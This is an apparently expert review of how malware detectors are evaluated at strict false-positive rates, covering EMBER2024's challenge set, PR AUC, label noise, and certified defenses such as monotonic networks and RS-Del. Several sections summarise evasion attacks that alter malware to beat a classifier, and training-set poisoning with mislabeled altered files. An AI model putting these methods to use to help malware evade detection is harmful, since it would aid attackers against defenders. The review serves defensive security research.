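In a test on card-fraud data, Berlin fitted the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. The realized FPR was 0.1005% at a target of 0.1%, and 0.0093% at a target of 0.01%. The second result is close to its target but imprecise, because it is based on 13 false alarms. Berlin gives its 95% interval as 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The threshold for the 0.01% target depended on about six transactions in the fitting data. The evaluation used a random split of a single dataset, so it did not test whether the scale stays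 accurate as legitimate activity changes.

Other recent detectors choose thresholds on validation data but accept more false positives. *AsmRAG* (2026), which compares parts of a program with known malicious code, limits false positives to 1%. That limit applies to individual functions in harmless programs, and a program can contain thousands of functions, so an operator can't directly infer from it how many harmless files would trigger an alarm.

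*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for attackers who query a company's directory of users and computers. For one set of models, its developers used validation data to choose the threshold with the highest TPR that kept false alarms below one per customer per day on average. In one validation run, this gave a TPR of 57% at an FPR of 8%. An 8% FPR meets this limit only if customers average about a dozen harmless items a day or fewer. For an earlier stage of the project, the developers chose a similar threshold on the test set.

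## EMBER2024 and malware that antivirus products first missed

Most large test sets take their labels from antivirus verdicts, so most of their malware is already recognized by antivirus products. A detector can do well on such a set and still miss the new malware that companies want machine learning to catch. To address this problem, EMBER2024, the newest dataset in the EMBER series, includes a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product consulted at first missed.

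### Sixty-four weeks of files

The files come from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. Between September 24, 2023 and December 14, 2024, Joyce and colleagues identified files on the day someone first submitted them. They saved the products' verdicts within 24 hours and collected the verdicts again at least 90 days later. From each week they kept 50,500 files, half malicious and half harmless. Windows programs make up 89% of these, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The first 52 weeks form the training set of 2,626,000 files, and the last 12 weeks form the test set of 606,000. The challenge set brings the total to 3,238,315.

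To remove near-duplicates, Joyce and colleagues compared files by their TLSH fingerprints, which are similar for similar files. They discarded a file if its fingerprint was too close to that of a file already chosen from the same week. They did not compare files from different weeks, so the training set can contain a near-copy of a test file.

The overlap could be large. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) grouped 57,293 malicious files from BODMAS, another Windows dataset, by their executable code. Keeping one file per group removed 80% of the files. In EMBER2024, 12 malware families account for a third of the malicious files. Operators do meet near-copies of old malware, so it is reasonable to leave them in the test, but a high TPR is then weaker evidence that a classifier detects new malware.

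Submission dates are also inexact, because a file can circulate for some time before anyone submits it to VirusTotal. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) cites earlier work in which an antivirus vendor could see a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. Raff and Kapoor also checked whether the compilation date stored inside a Windows program could replace the submission date. Only 22% of the test files had a compilation date within 30 days of first submission, and none of the models they trained could put the files in a useful order. Researchers without access to submission dates therefore can't easily build a temporal split. Some datasets don't have one. *RS-Del* (2023) reports that VTFeed, a collection of Windows programs used in research on raw-byte detectors, is split randomly, so its test files are generally no newer than its training files.

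### The baseline at 1% and at 0.1%

Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM model with the same settings as the SOREL-20M baseline. It has a TPR of 94.48% at an FPR of 1% on the test set. They took this figure from the test set's ROC curve, and EMBER2024 has no separate validation set for choosing a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues had criticized this practice four years earlier, and two of them, Raff and Holt, also worked on EMBER2024.

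The paper reports a ROC AUC of 0.9949 where it introduces the model and 0.9969 in the results table and discussion, apparently for the same model and files. It does not explain the difference. At 0.9949, the model ranks 0.51% of pairs of one malicious and one harmless file in the wrong order, compared with 0.31% at 0.9969.

Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%, but they show the TPR at that rate only as a point on a ROC curve with a logarithmic axis and don't state its value. The value is also missing from the repository's README and from *EMBER2024 Classifiers* (Joyce, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the page where others can download the trained models. Anyone could calculate it, since the repository includes an evaluation script and the test set is large enough. An FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 303 of the 303,000 harmless test files, which is enough to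 estimate the FPR to within about 12% of its value.

The ROC AUC cannot replace the missing number. Basciano and colleagues tested detectors in which a language model reads a text description of a program, and two versions had ROC AUCs of 0.9946 and 0.9943. On the test ROC curve at an FPR of 0.1%, the first caught 59% of the malware and the second 47%. Some of that difference may be due to chance. They tested on only some of their 14,534 harmless files, so fewer than 15 files determined the threshold.

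Even at a 1% false-positive rate, the baseline's precision would be much lower at a realistic base rate. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) plans to test detectors on EMBER2024 with much of the malware removed. One of its ratios, about 55 harmless files to each malicious one, comes from an audit by Huynh and colleagues, who describe it as close to what companies see on their computers. At that ratio, the baseline's precision would be 63%, compared with 99% on the balanced test set.

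### Precision-recall AUC

Recall is another name for the TPR. As the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, recall rises from 0 to 1 while precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the precision-recall AUC, or PR AUC:

$$\text{PR AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}(r)\, dr$$

where *r* is recall. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that ranks files at random scores the base rate, whereas its ROC AUC is 0.5 whatever the base rate.

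The challenge set contains only malware, so Joyce and colleagues combined it with the 303,000 harmless test files. That gives 48 harmless files for each malicious one, so random ranking would have a PR AUC of 0.02. The baseline's PR AUC was 0.57, down from 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Its ROC AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.954.

A ROC AUC of 0.954 means that the average challenge file scores higher than 95.4% of the harmless files. The other 4.6% are about 13,900 harmless files, more than twice the size of the whole challenge set, and an analyst working down from the highest score would have to check them all before reaching that average file. They barely affect the ROC AUC, which counts them as a share of all 303,000 harmless files, but they greatly reduce the PR AUC because precision compares them with the malware found so far.

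Joyce and colleagues also trained a separate model for each file format. The third column below is calculated from the number of files in each set.

| Format | Challenge files | Harmless files per challenge file | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 3,225 | 56 | 0.969 | 0.66 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 814 | 74 | 0.950 | 0.47 |
| Windows, .NET | 805 | 37 | 0.987 | 0.85 |
| Android | 256 | 94 | 0.910 | 0.24 |
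| Linux | 386 | 8 | 0.931 | 0.60 |
| PDF | 805 | 7 | 0.907 | 0.78 |

The 64-bit Windows model has a higher ROC AUC than the PDF model but a much lower PR AUC. However, its malware is mixed in with ten times as many harmless files. Joyce and colleagues describe Android and 64-bit Windows files as particularly difficult. These two formats have the most harmless files per challenge file, which explains part of their low PR AUC.

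ROC AUC and PR AUC can rank two models differently even on the same files. On the Android challenge files, the model trained on all six formats had a lower ROC AUC than the Android model, 0.87 against 0.91, but a far higher PR AUC, 0.76 against 0.24. If these figures are right, the Android model ranks the files better overall but gives many more harmless apps very high scores. An operator with a strict FPR limit should prefer the general model, although 256 malicious apps is a small sample on which to base that choice.

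### How much harder the challenge files are

The drop in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.57 mixes two changes, since the challenge test has harder malware and also less of it. A rough calculation can separate them. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious files, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width. The ROC AUC then fixes the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

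where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the ordinary test set, an AUC of 0.9969 gives a distance of 3.87. That predicts a TPR of 93.9% at an FPR of 1%, close to the reported 94.48%, so the approximation is reasonable in this range. With 48 harmless files for each malicious one, the same curves give a PR AUC of about 0.94.

Most of the drop to 0.57 therefore comes from the malware being harder to detect. The calculation gives a TPR of about 52% at an FPR of 1% when applied to the challenge set's own ROC AUC. Joyce and colleagues report no TPR for the challenge set, but this estimate suggests that the baseline misses about half of these files at a threshold where it misses 6% of ordinary malware.

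Even so, the test may be too easy. Joyce and colleagues collected challenge files from all 64 weeks to get as many as possible. Raff and Kapoor counted 4,868 Windows programs among them, of which only 605 first appeared after the training period. The other 88% appeared during it, so the model could train on malware from later weeks than the challenge file. That malware could include close relatives of the file, because Joyce and colleagues excluded near-duplicates only from the same week. A detector in use on the day the file appeared would not have had those examples. Results on the 605 newer files alone would be more realistic but less precise.

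How the files were selected also limits what the result means. A challenge file had to be undetected by every product at first and later detected by at least five, so the set excludes malware that the products still miss.

### Families absent from training

EMBER2024's test set includes 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set. When Joyce and colleagues tested the baseline on these files and the same 303,000 harmless files, its PR AUC was 0.90. They conclude that performance "clearly degrades" on new families.

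The number alone is not enough to conclude that new families are harder for this model than familiar ones. This test has 112 harmless files for each malicious one, while the ordinary test set has equal numbers of each. The bell-curve calculation also gives about 0.90 for ordinary malware at a ratio of 112 to 1. A fair comparison would draw 2,709 malicious files at random from known families and score them against the same harmless files.

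The splits that Patel and colleagues built from 184 malware families provide better evidence that unfamiliar families can be hard to detect. They trained a separate MalConv model on each family, using 8,000 malicious and 8,000 harmless files per model, and measured how much of every other family it detected. In the resulting 184-by-184 table of detection rates, they searched for ten training families and ten test families such that a model trained on any one of the training families detected roughly the same share of each test family. The target share was 90% for an easy split, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one. They made ten splits of each kind.

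| Model | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short byte sequences | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConv GCT, a later version | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| Boosted trees | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

Splits designed around MalConv's weaknesses were also hard for boosted trees, which use quite different features. The difficulty must therefore come partly from the malware itself, so these splits are useful for comparing models.

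These figures are much less useful for predicting how a model would do in practice, because Patel and colleagues chose the families for their difficulty and reported no false-positive rates. They call the figures accuracy, but the test sets seem to be half harmless, so a model that flags nothing would score 50%. An accuracy of 33.5% would mean the model flagged at least 33% of harmless files. The figures may instead be the share of malware detected. In either case, they don't measure performance at an FPR of 0.1%.

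A change of data source can have a similar effect. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that detectors built on EMBER features did substantially worse on ERMDS, another Windows dataset. Adding ERMDS to the training data made them worse on SOREL-20M.

### Files on which antivirus products disagree

A TPR also depends on which files count as malware. According to *EMBERSim* (2023), more than 40 antivirus products detected each malicious file in the original EMBER dataset. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a minimum of four detections. EMBER2024 requires detections by five products with no known relationship to one another, since several products that license the same scanning engine provide little more evidence than one. Malware that 40 products recognize is mostly easy to detect, so the same detector could have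 a lower TPR on EMBER2024 than on the original EMBER just because the newer dataset includes less obvious malware.

Joyce and colleagues count a file as harmless if no product detects it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The waiting period makes sense because *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) reports that detection improves most in the first 30 days. But some malware goes undetected for longer. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) describes 190,000 files that no product detected but may be malicious because they belong to groups of similar files that are mostly malware. *AndroTruth* (2025) contains Android malware that experts had confirmed, including some samples of the Gigabud family that no product detected.

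Such mistakes matter most at a strict threshold. If one in a thousand of the EMBER2024 test files labeled harmless were really malware that the antivirus products had missed, a perfect detector would correctly flag those 303 files but appear to have an FPR of 0.1%. To reach a measured FPR of 0.01%, its operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed most of them.

Joyce and colleagues discarded files that fell between the two rules, such as those that only one to four products detected. This makes the TPR and the FPR both look better than an operator would find them. Here is an invented example of 100,000 files:

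| Group | Files | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that five or more products detect | 1,000 | 950 |
| Malware that one to four products detect | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless files that one to four products detect | 800 | 40 |
| Harmless files that no product detects | 98,000 | 98 |

A test without the two middle groups gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%. Over all the files, the TPR is 87.5% and the FPR is 0.14%. To bring the FPR back to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold and miss even more malware. The example assumes that files on which antivirus products disagree are also hard for the new detector. That seems likely, because malware that looks harmless and harmless programs that look malicious should be hard for both to classify.

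The size of the effect in EMBER2024 is unknown because Joyce and colleagues do not say how many files they discarded. The 200,000 unlabeled files in EMBER2018 could be used to study it. According to *EMBERSim*, these files appear to be spread evenly over the possible numbers of detections. Running a detector on them would show how many disputed files it flags, but not how often it is right.

### Malware altered to beat a particular model

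In an evasion attack, the attacker targets a particular detector, but as far as anyone knows, nobody designed the challenge files to defeat Joyce and colleagues' baseline. Some of the files' creators were probably trying to get past antivirus products, and other files may have gone undetected at first because they were new or rare.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, from May 2026, provides 77,943 Windows files of this second kind. Košťál and Jureček started from public malware collections and ran five alteration tools in six configurations. The tools add unused sections or imports to a program, append harmless content or compress the file. They generally kept the altered version of each file with the lowest score from the EMBER2018 model, provided the file had not grown too much. They did this for one set of files labeled by malware family and another labeled by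 type, such as spyware.

| | Family set | Type set |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Detected before alteration | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, evaded after alteration | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
| Of these, still detected | 309 | 1,965 |

The 98% is an attack success rate against the EMBER2018 model, for an attacker who could try six configurations and pick the best result. It excludes the 58% of files in the family set that the model had missed before any alteration. The detection rate under attack was 0.7% for the family set and 5.7% for the type set. The model also flagged 3,219 altered files whose originals it had passed.

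Košťál and Jureček counted a file as evading if it scored below 0.871. They chose this threshold because it gave the EMBER2017 model a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but they acknowledge that they did not check it on the 2018 model. The 98% figure was therefore measured at an unknown false-positive rate.

The attack success rate could be higher or lower at another threshold, because the threshold determines both which original files count as detected and which altered ones escape. Košťál and Jureček publish a score for every file, so others can recalculate these rates. Recalculation would still not be a complete test, because an attacker facing a lower threshold would keep altering the files. One of the tools, MAB-Malware, removes unnecessary changes once a file evades detection, which can leave the file's score just below the threshold used in the attack.

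The altered files were much less successful at evading other detectors. Most of ten leading antivirus products resisted them, although some of the other products on VirusTotal did not. The tools also seldom succeeded against the EMBER2024 model. That model detected 97.6% of the unaltered family set, while the EMBER2018 model detected 42%. Košťál and Jureček give no false-positive rate for that comparison, and the newer model's training data may include some of the same malware. They also did not test whether the altered programs still worked, so some of the files that evaded detection may be broken.

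If altered malware also evades the products that supply the labels, it may enter the next training set as harmless and weaken the next classifier. Košťál and Jureček simulated this with a new boosted-tree model, which at first missed 26.1% of the altered files in the family set. When altered malware labeled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the model missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.996 on unaltered files. Adding correctly labeled altered malware generally reduced the share that the model missed.

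## Monotonic and randomized detectors whose guarantees depend on the threshold

Training on altered malware mostly helps against alterations that someone has already tried. Some researchers have built detectors that provably withstand certain alterations, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. In a monotonic detector, adding content to a file can never lower its score. A randomized detector classifies many copies of a file, each with random bytes missing, and takes a vote, with a guarantee that changing a few bytes cannot reverse the result. Both guarantees apply only to malware that the detector flags before it is altered, so their usefulness depends on how much malware the detector flags at a tolerable FPR.

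### Why a monotonic detector ignores signs of harmlessness

Suppose a detector describes each file by a list of features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score *f* is monotonic if

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every feature } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot lower the score. If the original file scores above the threshold, so does every version with added content. This holds at any threshold, so the attack success rate is zero and detection under attack equals the clean TPR. However, the constraint lowers the clean TPR at a given FPR.

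An invented detector with three features shows why monotonicity reduces performance. It adds 3 points if a program reads saved passwords and 2 if it sends data to a server. The ordinary version subtracts 4 points if the program includes a help manual, which is more common in harmless software. The monotonic version cannot subtract points, so the manual does not affect its score.

| File | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
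|---|---|---|
| Password stealer | 5 | 5 |
| The same stealer with a help manual added | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless password manager with a help manual | 1 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, the ordinary detector catches the stealer and allows the password manager, but the attacker can evade it by adding a manual to the stealer. The operator of the monotonic detector must either flag the password manager or raise the threshold and miss the stealer. More training would not help, because the password manager has every feature that the stealer has, and any monotonic detector must therefore score it at least as high.

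A monotonic detector can still use signs of harmlessness that are hard for attackers to fake. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses features that are 1 when a program lacks a signature from a particular trusted company. An attacker can easily strip a signature, but that only raises the score, and getting malware signed by Microsoft or Dell is much harder. Microsoft credits this work in an explanation of monotonic models and points out that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one.

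### Networks without negative weights

Forbidding negative weights is a simple way to make a detector monotonic. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) does this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step, both in MalConv and in a linear model that looks for six-byte sequences. The linear model flags a file when the weights of the sequences it contains total more than a fixed amount. Harmless training files help to determine that amount, but sequences typical of harmless software end up with a weight of zero.

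Fleshman and colleagues trained on two million files and tested on 80,000. To attack MalConv, they appended an unused section to 1,000 malicious files and filled it with bytes calculated to lower the score. For the linear model, they appended the sequences with the most negative weights, and 41 of them were enough for every file to evade detection.

| Detector | ROC AUC | TPR | Precision | Attack success rate |
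|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 98.1 | 97.2% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 95.3 | 88.8% | 90.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 99.6 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 95.5 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

In theory, the 0.6% should be zero. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. The appended section replaced some of the padding, so adding content to the file removed a feature from the model's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing the model from learning anything from padding.

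The paper gives no FPR, but the reported accuracy, precision and TPR imply a rate of roughly 7% to 10% for all four detectors. At the company with a million files a day, that would be 70,000 to 100,000 false alarms. The constraint lowered TPR by 8 to 10 points without noticeably reducing this very high FPR. Fleshman and colleagues argue that the constraint still suits security products, because it mainly reduces detections and missed malware is preferable to false alarms in those products.

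The AUC also does not indicate how much detection would remain at a target FPR of 0.1%. The byte-sequence model that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a high AUC but detected nothing at that FPR.

For spam, the constraint also increased false alarms. On a collection of email from 2007, an attacker could get every spam message past the ordinary filter by appending four words. The non-negative filter resisted this attack, but its TPR was 94.0%, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary filter. If the test messages contained the same share of spam as the whole collection, the reported precision implies that the non-negative filter flagged about 7% of legitimate mail, up from about 0.2%.

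*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) compares an ordinary network with a non-negative one at equal TPR, using 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. Both networks caught 93.7% of the malware, but the FPR was 0.21% for the ordinary network and 0.75% for the non-negative one. The million-file company would get 2,100 false alarms a day with the ordinary network and 7,500 with the non-negative one. In return, an attack that succeeded on 96.7% of malware against the ordinary network never succeeded against the non-negative one. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them, and the best such network did worse on every measure.

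### Monotonic trees on PDFs and on Windows programs

Two studies of monotonic boosted trees seem to disagree about how much monotonicity reduces detection performance. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) obtained about 99% accuracy with an FPR below 2%. Incer and colleagues obtained a detection rate of only 62% at an FPR of 1%.

Chen and colleagues used Contagio, a small collection of PDF documents, with 2,698 harmless and 3,448 malicious files in the test set. Their monotonic models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.1%, compared with 99.95% for an ordinary neural network. The monotonic model with 1,000 trees made 58 errors, and 48 of them were false alarms, an FPR of 1.78%. The ordinary network raised two false alarms, an FPR of 0.07%. Two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval is 0.009% to 0.27%), but chance does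 not explain the difference between 2 and 48.

Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks with narrower guarantees. A PDF is a tree of objects, and in their data 42 different branches could attach to its root. They trained networks to keep flagging a malicious PDF after any change within a set number of branches, and used formal verification to check how many files this held for.

| Changes the detector should withstand | FPR | False alarms |
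|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.07% | 2 |
| Deletions in one branch | 0.33% | 9 |
| Insertions in one branch | 0.59% | 16 |
| Deletions in two branches | 1.04% | 28 |
| Insertions in all branches | 1.93% | 52 |
| Any insertion (monotonic, 1,000 trees) | 1.78% | 48 |

The network trained to withstand insertions anywhere has almost the same FPR as the monotonic trees, although the models are very different. This suggests that the guarantee itself causes the false alarms. The more altered versions of a malicious PDF a detector must flag, the more of those versions resemble harmless documents. Chen and colleagues did not set these detectors to a common FPR, so the table doesn't show what each would detect at an FPR of 0.1%, which would allow only two false alarms on this test set.

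Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who removes or moves content. In one attack, Chen and colleagues moved the malicious code to a different trigger point in the document and deleted other objects. They evaded the 100-tree monotonic model with every PDF they tried, changing at most ten features.

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. They also chose features based on which changes an attacker could easily make. They kept a program's imported functions, because adding an unused import is easy but removing a needed one may break the malware. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because attackers can change those at will. This left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

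Averaged over the five dates, the monotonic detector had a TPR of 61.9% at an FPR of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features had 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. It includes the effects of both the monotonic constraint and the loss of half the features, which they did not measure separately.

Most of the contrast with the PDF result comes from the data. The ordinary PDF detector missed about one malicious file in 3,448, while the ordinary Windows detector missed a quarter of the malware. In both studies, the monotonic detector was clearly worse than an ordinary detector on the same files. It raised 24 times as many false alarms on PDFs at nearly the same TPR, and it missed more malware among Windows programs at nearly the same FPR.

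Incer and colleagues trained both Windows detectors with a loss function that targets an FPR of 1%, though they do not explain how they tuned it. The FPR of their monotonic detector from July 2013 rose from 0.78% on the scans immediately after training to 4.2% in November and 10.3% the following February. The ordinary detector's FPR rose from 0.81% to 9.2% and then 10.7%. Even a perfect guarantee against added content does not prevent the FPR from rising when harmless software changes.

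### Detection below an FPR of 1%

For the November 2013 test, Incer and colleagues also report results at stricter settings.

| Monotonic: FPR | Monotonic: TPR | Ordinary: FPR | Ordinary: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92% | 62.0% | 0.86% | 71.9% |
| 0.60% | 52.6% | 0.64% | 65.9% |
| 0.33% | 45.6% | 0.34% | 58.8% |
| 0.24% | 37.2% | not reported | not reported |

Several of their monotonic models had nearly the same FPR but TPRs up to three points apart, so small changes in the gap between the columns mean little. The TPR in the monotonic column falls much further, from 62% in the first row to 37% in the last, where the FPR is 0.24%. Raising the threshold further to reach an FPR of 0.1% could only lower the TPR. The guarantee holds at every setting, but it covers only the malware that the detector catches at that setting.

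Incer and colleagues combined the ordinary and monotonic detectors by flagging a file if either one flags it. Adding content can then get a file past the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one. The combination needs stricter thresholds because each detector contributes false alarms. With the monotonic detector set to an FPR of about 0.5%, the combination had an average TPR of 75% over the five dates at an FPR of 1.0%, and the monotonic detector alone caught 56%.

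| Detector at an FPR of about 1% | Clean TPR | Share of malware that added content cannot free |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | no guarantee |
| Monotonic | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Combined | 75.2% | 56.0% |

This seems a much better tradeoff than the monotonic detector alone. It gives up six points of guaranteed detection and regains all of the lost clean TPR. It is unclear whether it would work as well at 0.1% FPR, since the monotonic part would then need an even lower FPR.

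### Features that an attacker can lower

The guarantee fails if added content can reduce a feature. EMBER's features include the proportion of each byte value in a file, and appending text full of one letter lowers the proportions of all the other values. An attacker who only adds content can therefore still evade a monotonic model trained on such features.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, demonstrated this and proposed ERDALT as a remedy. They altered malware with existing tools and recorded how each alteration changed the features. ERDALT learns combinations of features that those changes do not lower, and feeds them into a monotonic network. For example, an attacker might replace one function for creating files with an equivalent one. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's, but their sum stays the same,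 so the network can use the sum.

They tested each detector with eight attacks on 200 malicious files that it had initially detected. The last column gives the share of these files that the detector still caught whichever attack was used.

| Detector using EMBER features | ROC AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6 | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | 87.4 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0% |
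| Boosted trees | 97.5 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5% |
| Random forest, only features that the attacks never lowered | 95.2 | 100% |

ERDALT beats the ordinary network on both measures but loses on both to a random forest with simple feature selection. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker can make, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust.

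They report neither an FPR nor the threshold at which they ran the attacks, so readers cannot use the last column to compare the detectors at equal FPRs. The test set has 4,611 harmless files, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean about five false alarms.

Gimenez and colleagues also hand-picked 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower. Monotonic models using these features resisted every attack, but adding the monotonic constraint reduced the AUC of boosted trees from 92.3 to 76.2. A model with an AUC that low is unlikely to be useful at a strict threshold.

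The paper's theoretical result is that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one, given suitably transformed features. The paper defines robustness at a single threshold, but the proof assumes that alterations never lower the score at all. This difference matters for anyone who adjusts thresholds. If an attacker can lower one file's score from 0.9 to 0.6 but no further, the detector is robust for that file at a threshold of 0.5 and evadable at 0.7.

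Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) introduced MalSets, the newest monotonic detector, for Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. It reduces the performance lost to monotonicity by using more features. Older detectors recognize a fixed list of features, often 10,000, that developers choose during training. MalSets converts the text of every feature, such as a permission or a web address, into 200 numbers. It keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions across all the app's features, then adds up these maxima with positive weights to get the final score. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score.

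More features help because fewer malicious apps then have the same problem as the password stealer in the example, where some harmless app shares every feature the detector can see. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a list of 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000 and 3% when it uses every feature.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and updated them every month. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic constraint and 23.9 for the best older monotonic detector, a boosted-tree model. An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps was able to hide 96.5% of the malware that the unconstrained version detected, but none of the malware that MalSets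 detected. The paper lists FPR among its measures, but its results tables report only F1, so it is unclear how much of MalSets' improvement over the older detector would remain at a strict FPR.

### Voting over randomly shortened copies

Monotonic detectors allow unlimited additions but guarantee nothing if an attacker removes a malicious feature. The detector in *RS-Del* makes the opposite trade, covering insertions, deletions and substitutions of any bytes, but only a limited number of them. It handles a file as follows:

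1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte with probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Run a version of MalConv, trained on such shortened files, on every copy.
3. Calculate the vote share *μ*, the fraction of copies that MalConv flags.
4. Flag the file if *μ* exceeds a threshold *ν*.

For a flagged file, the certified radius is the number of byte edits that provably cannot reverse the verdict:

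$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If an attacker overwrites *r* bytes, a random copy omits all of them with probability $p^r$. Such a copy is identical to one made from the original file, so MalConv classifies it the same way. MalConv can classify only the remaining copies differently, so the vote share falls by at most $1-p^r$. The file stays flagged as long as $\mu - (1-p^r)$ is above *ν*, and solving for *r* gives the formula for substitutions. The paper's proof extends it to insertions and deletions.

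At a deletion probability of 99.5%, each copy keeps only about one byte in 200. MalConv with deletion still reached 96.5% accuracy on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, compared with 98.9% for ordinary MalConv.

| Deletion probability | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
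| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

Accuracy fell more on VTFeed, where a deletion probability of 99% reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%, with the same median radius of 68 bytes.

*RS-Del* also reports a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes on Sleipnir2, meaning that the detector classifies 91% of test files correctly and no change of up to 128 bytes can alter those verdicts. This figure includes harmless files, whose developers have little reason to want them flagged as malware. These main results are accuracies, so they do not show how much certification lowers the detection rate at a fixed FPR.

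### How the certificate shrinks

All the median radii in the table equal or nearly equal the maximum the formula allows with a vote threshold of one half. The typical file therefore gets nearly unanimous votes, and its certificate depends mostly on the threshold. The table below applies the formula to a malicious file that MalConv flags in 99% of copies, with a deletion probability of 99.5%. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, which is the largest radius any file can have.

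| Vote threshold | Certified radius at a 99% vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440 bytes | 459 bytes |
| 50% | 134 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 90% | 18 bytes | 21 bytes |
| 95% | 8 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 98% | 2 bytes | 4 bytes |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% leaves this file flagged but shortens its certificate from 134 bytes to 18. Above 99.5%, no file can be certified against a change to even one byte, because a copy has only a 99.5% chance of omitting the changed byte. The certified accuracy of 91% is sensitive to the threshold for the same reason. A malicious file can be certified against 128 edits only if the vote threshold is at most $0.995^{128}$, or about 53%. If an operator had to set it at 60% to limit false alarms, no malicious file would have a certificate of that size.

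An operator can also reduce false alarms by making MalConv stricter and leaving the vote threshold at 50%. MalConv then flags fewer copies of each file. If the vote share of the malicious file fell from 99% to 70%, its certified radius would fall from 134 bytes to 44. Both methods shrink the certified radius because they reduce the distance between the vote share and the threshold.

*RS-Del* also shows that adjusting the threshold can help the defender. Using different thresholds for the two classes raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. For a file whose copies are all classified as malicious, that radius corresponds to a vote threshold of about 5%, so the detector flags a file if one copy in twenty looks malicious. Lowering the threshold this far can only increase the number of false alarms, and the unchanged accuracy does not show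 by how much.

A strict threshold also requires more copies. The detector can't check every possible copy of a file, so it estimates the vote share from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. If all 1,000 sampled copies are flagged, the 95% lower bound is only 99.7%. With that bound, the certificate is 137 bytes at a vote threshold of 50%, but at a threshold of 99.8% the sample would not establish that the file should be flagged. An operator who certified a million files a day with 1,000 copies each would need a billion runs of MalConv a day.

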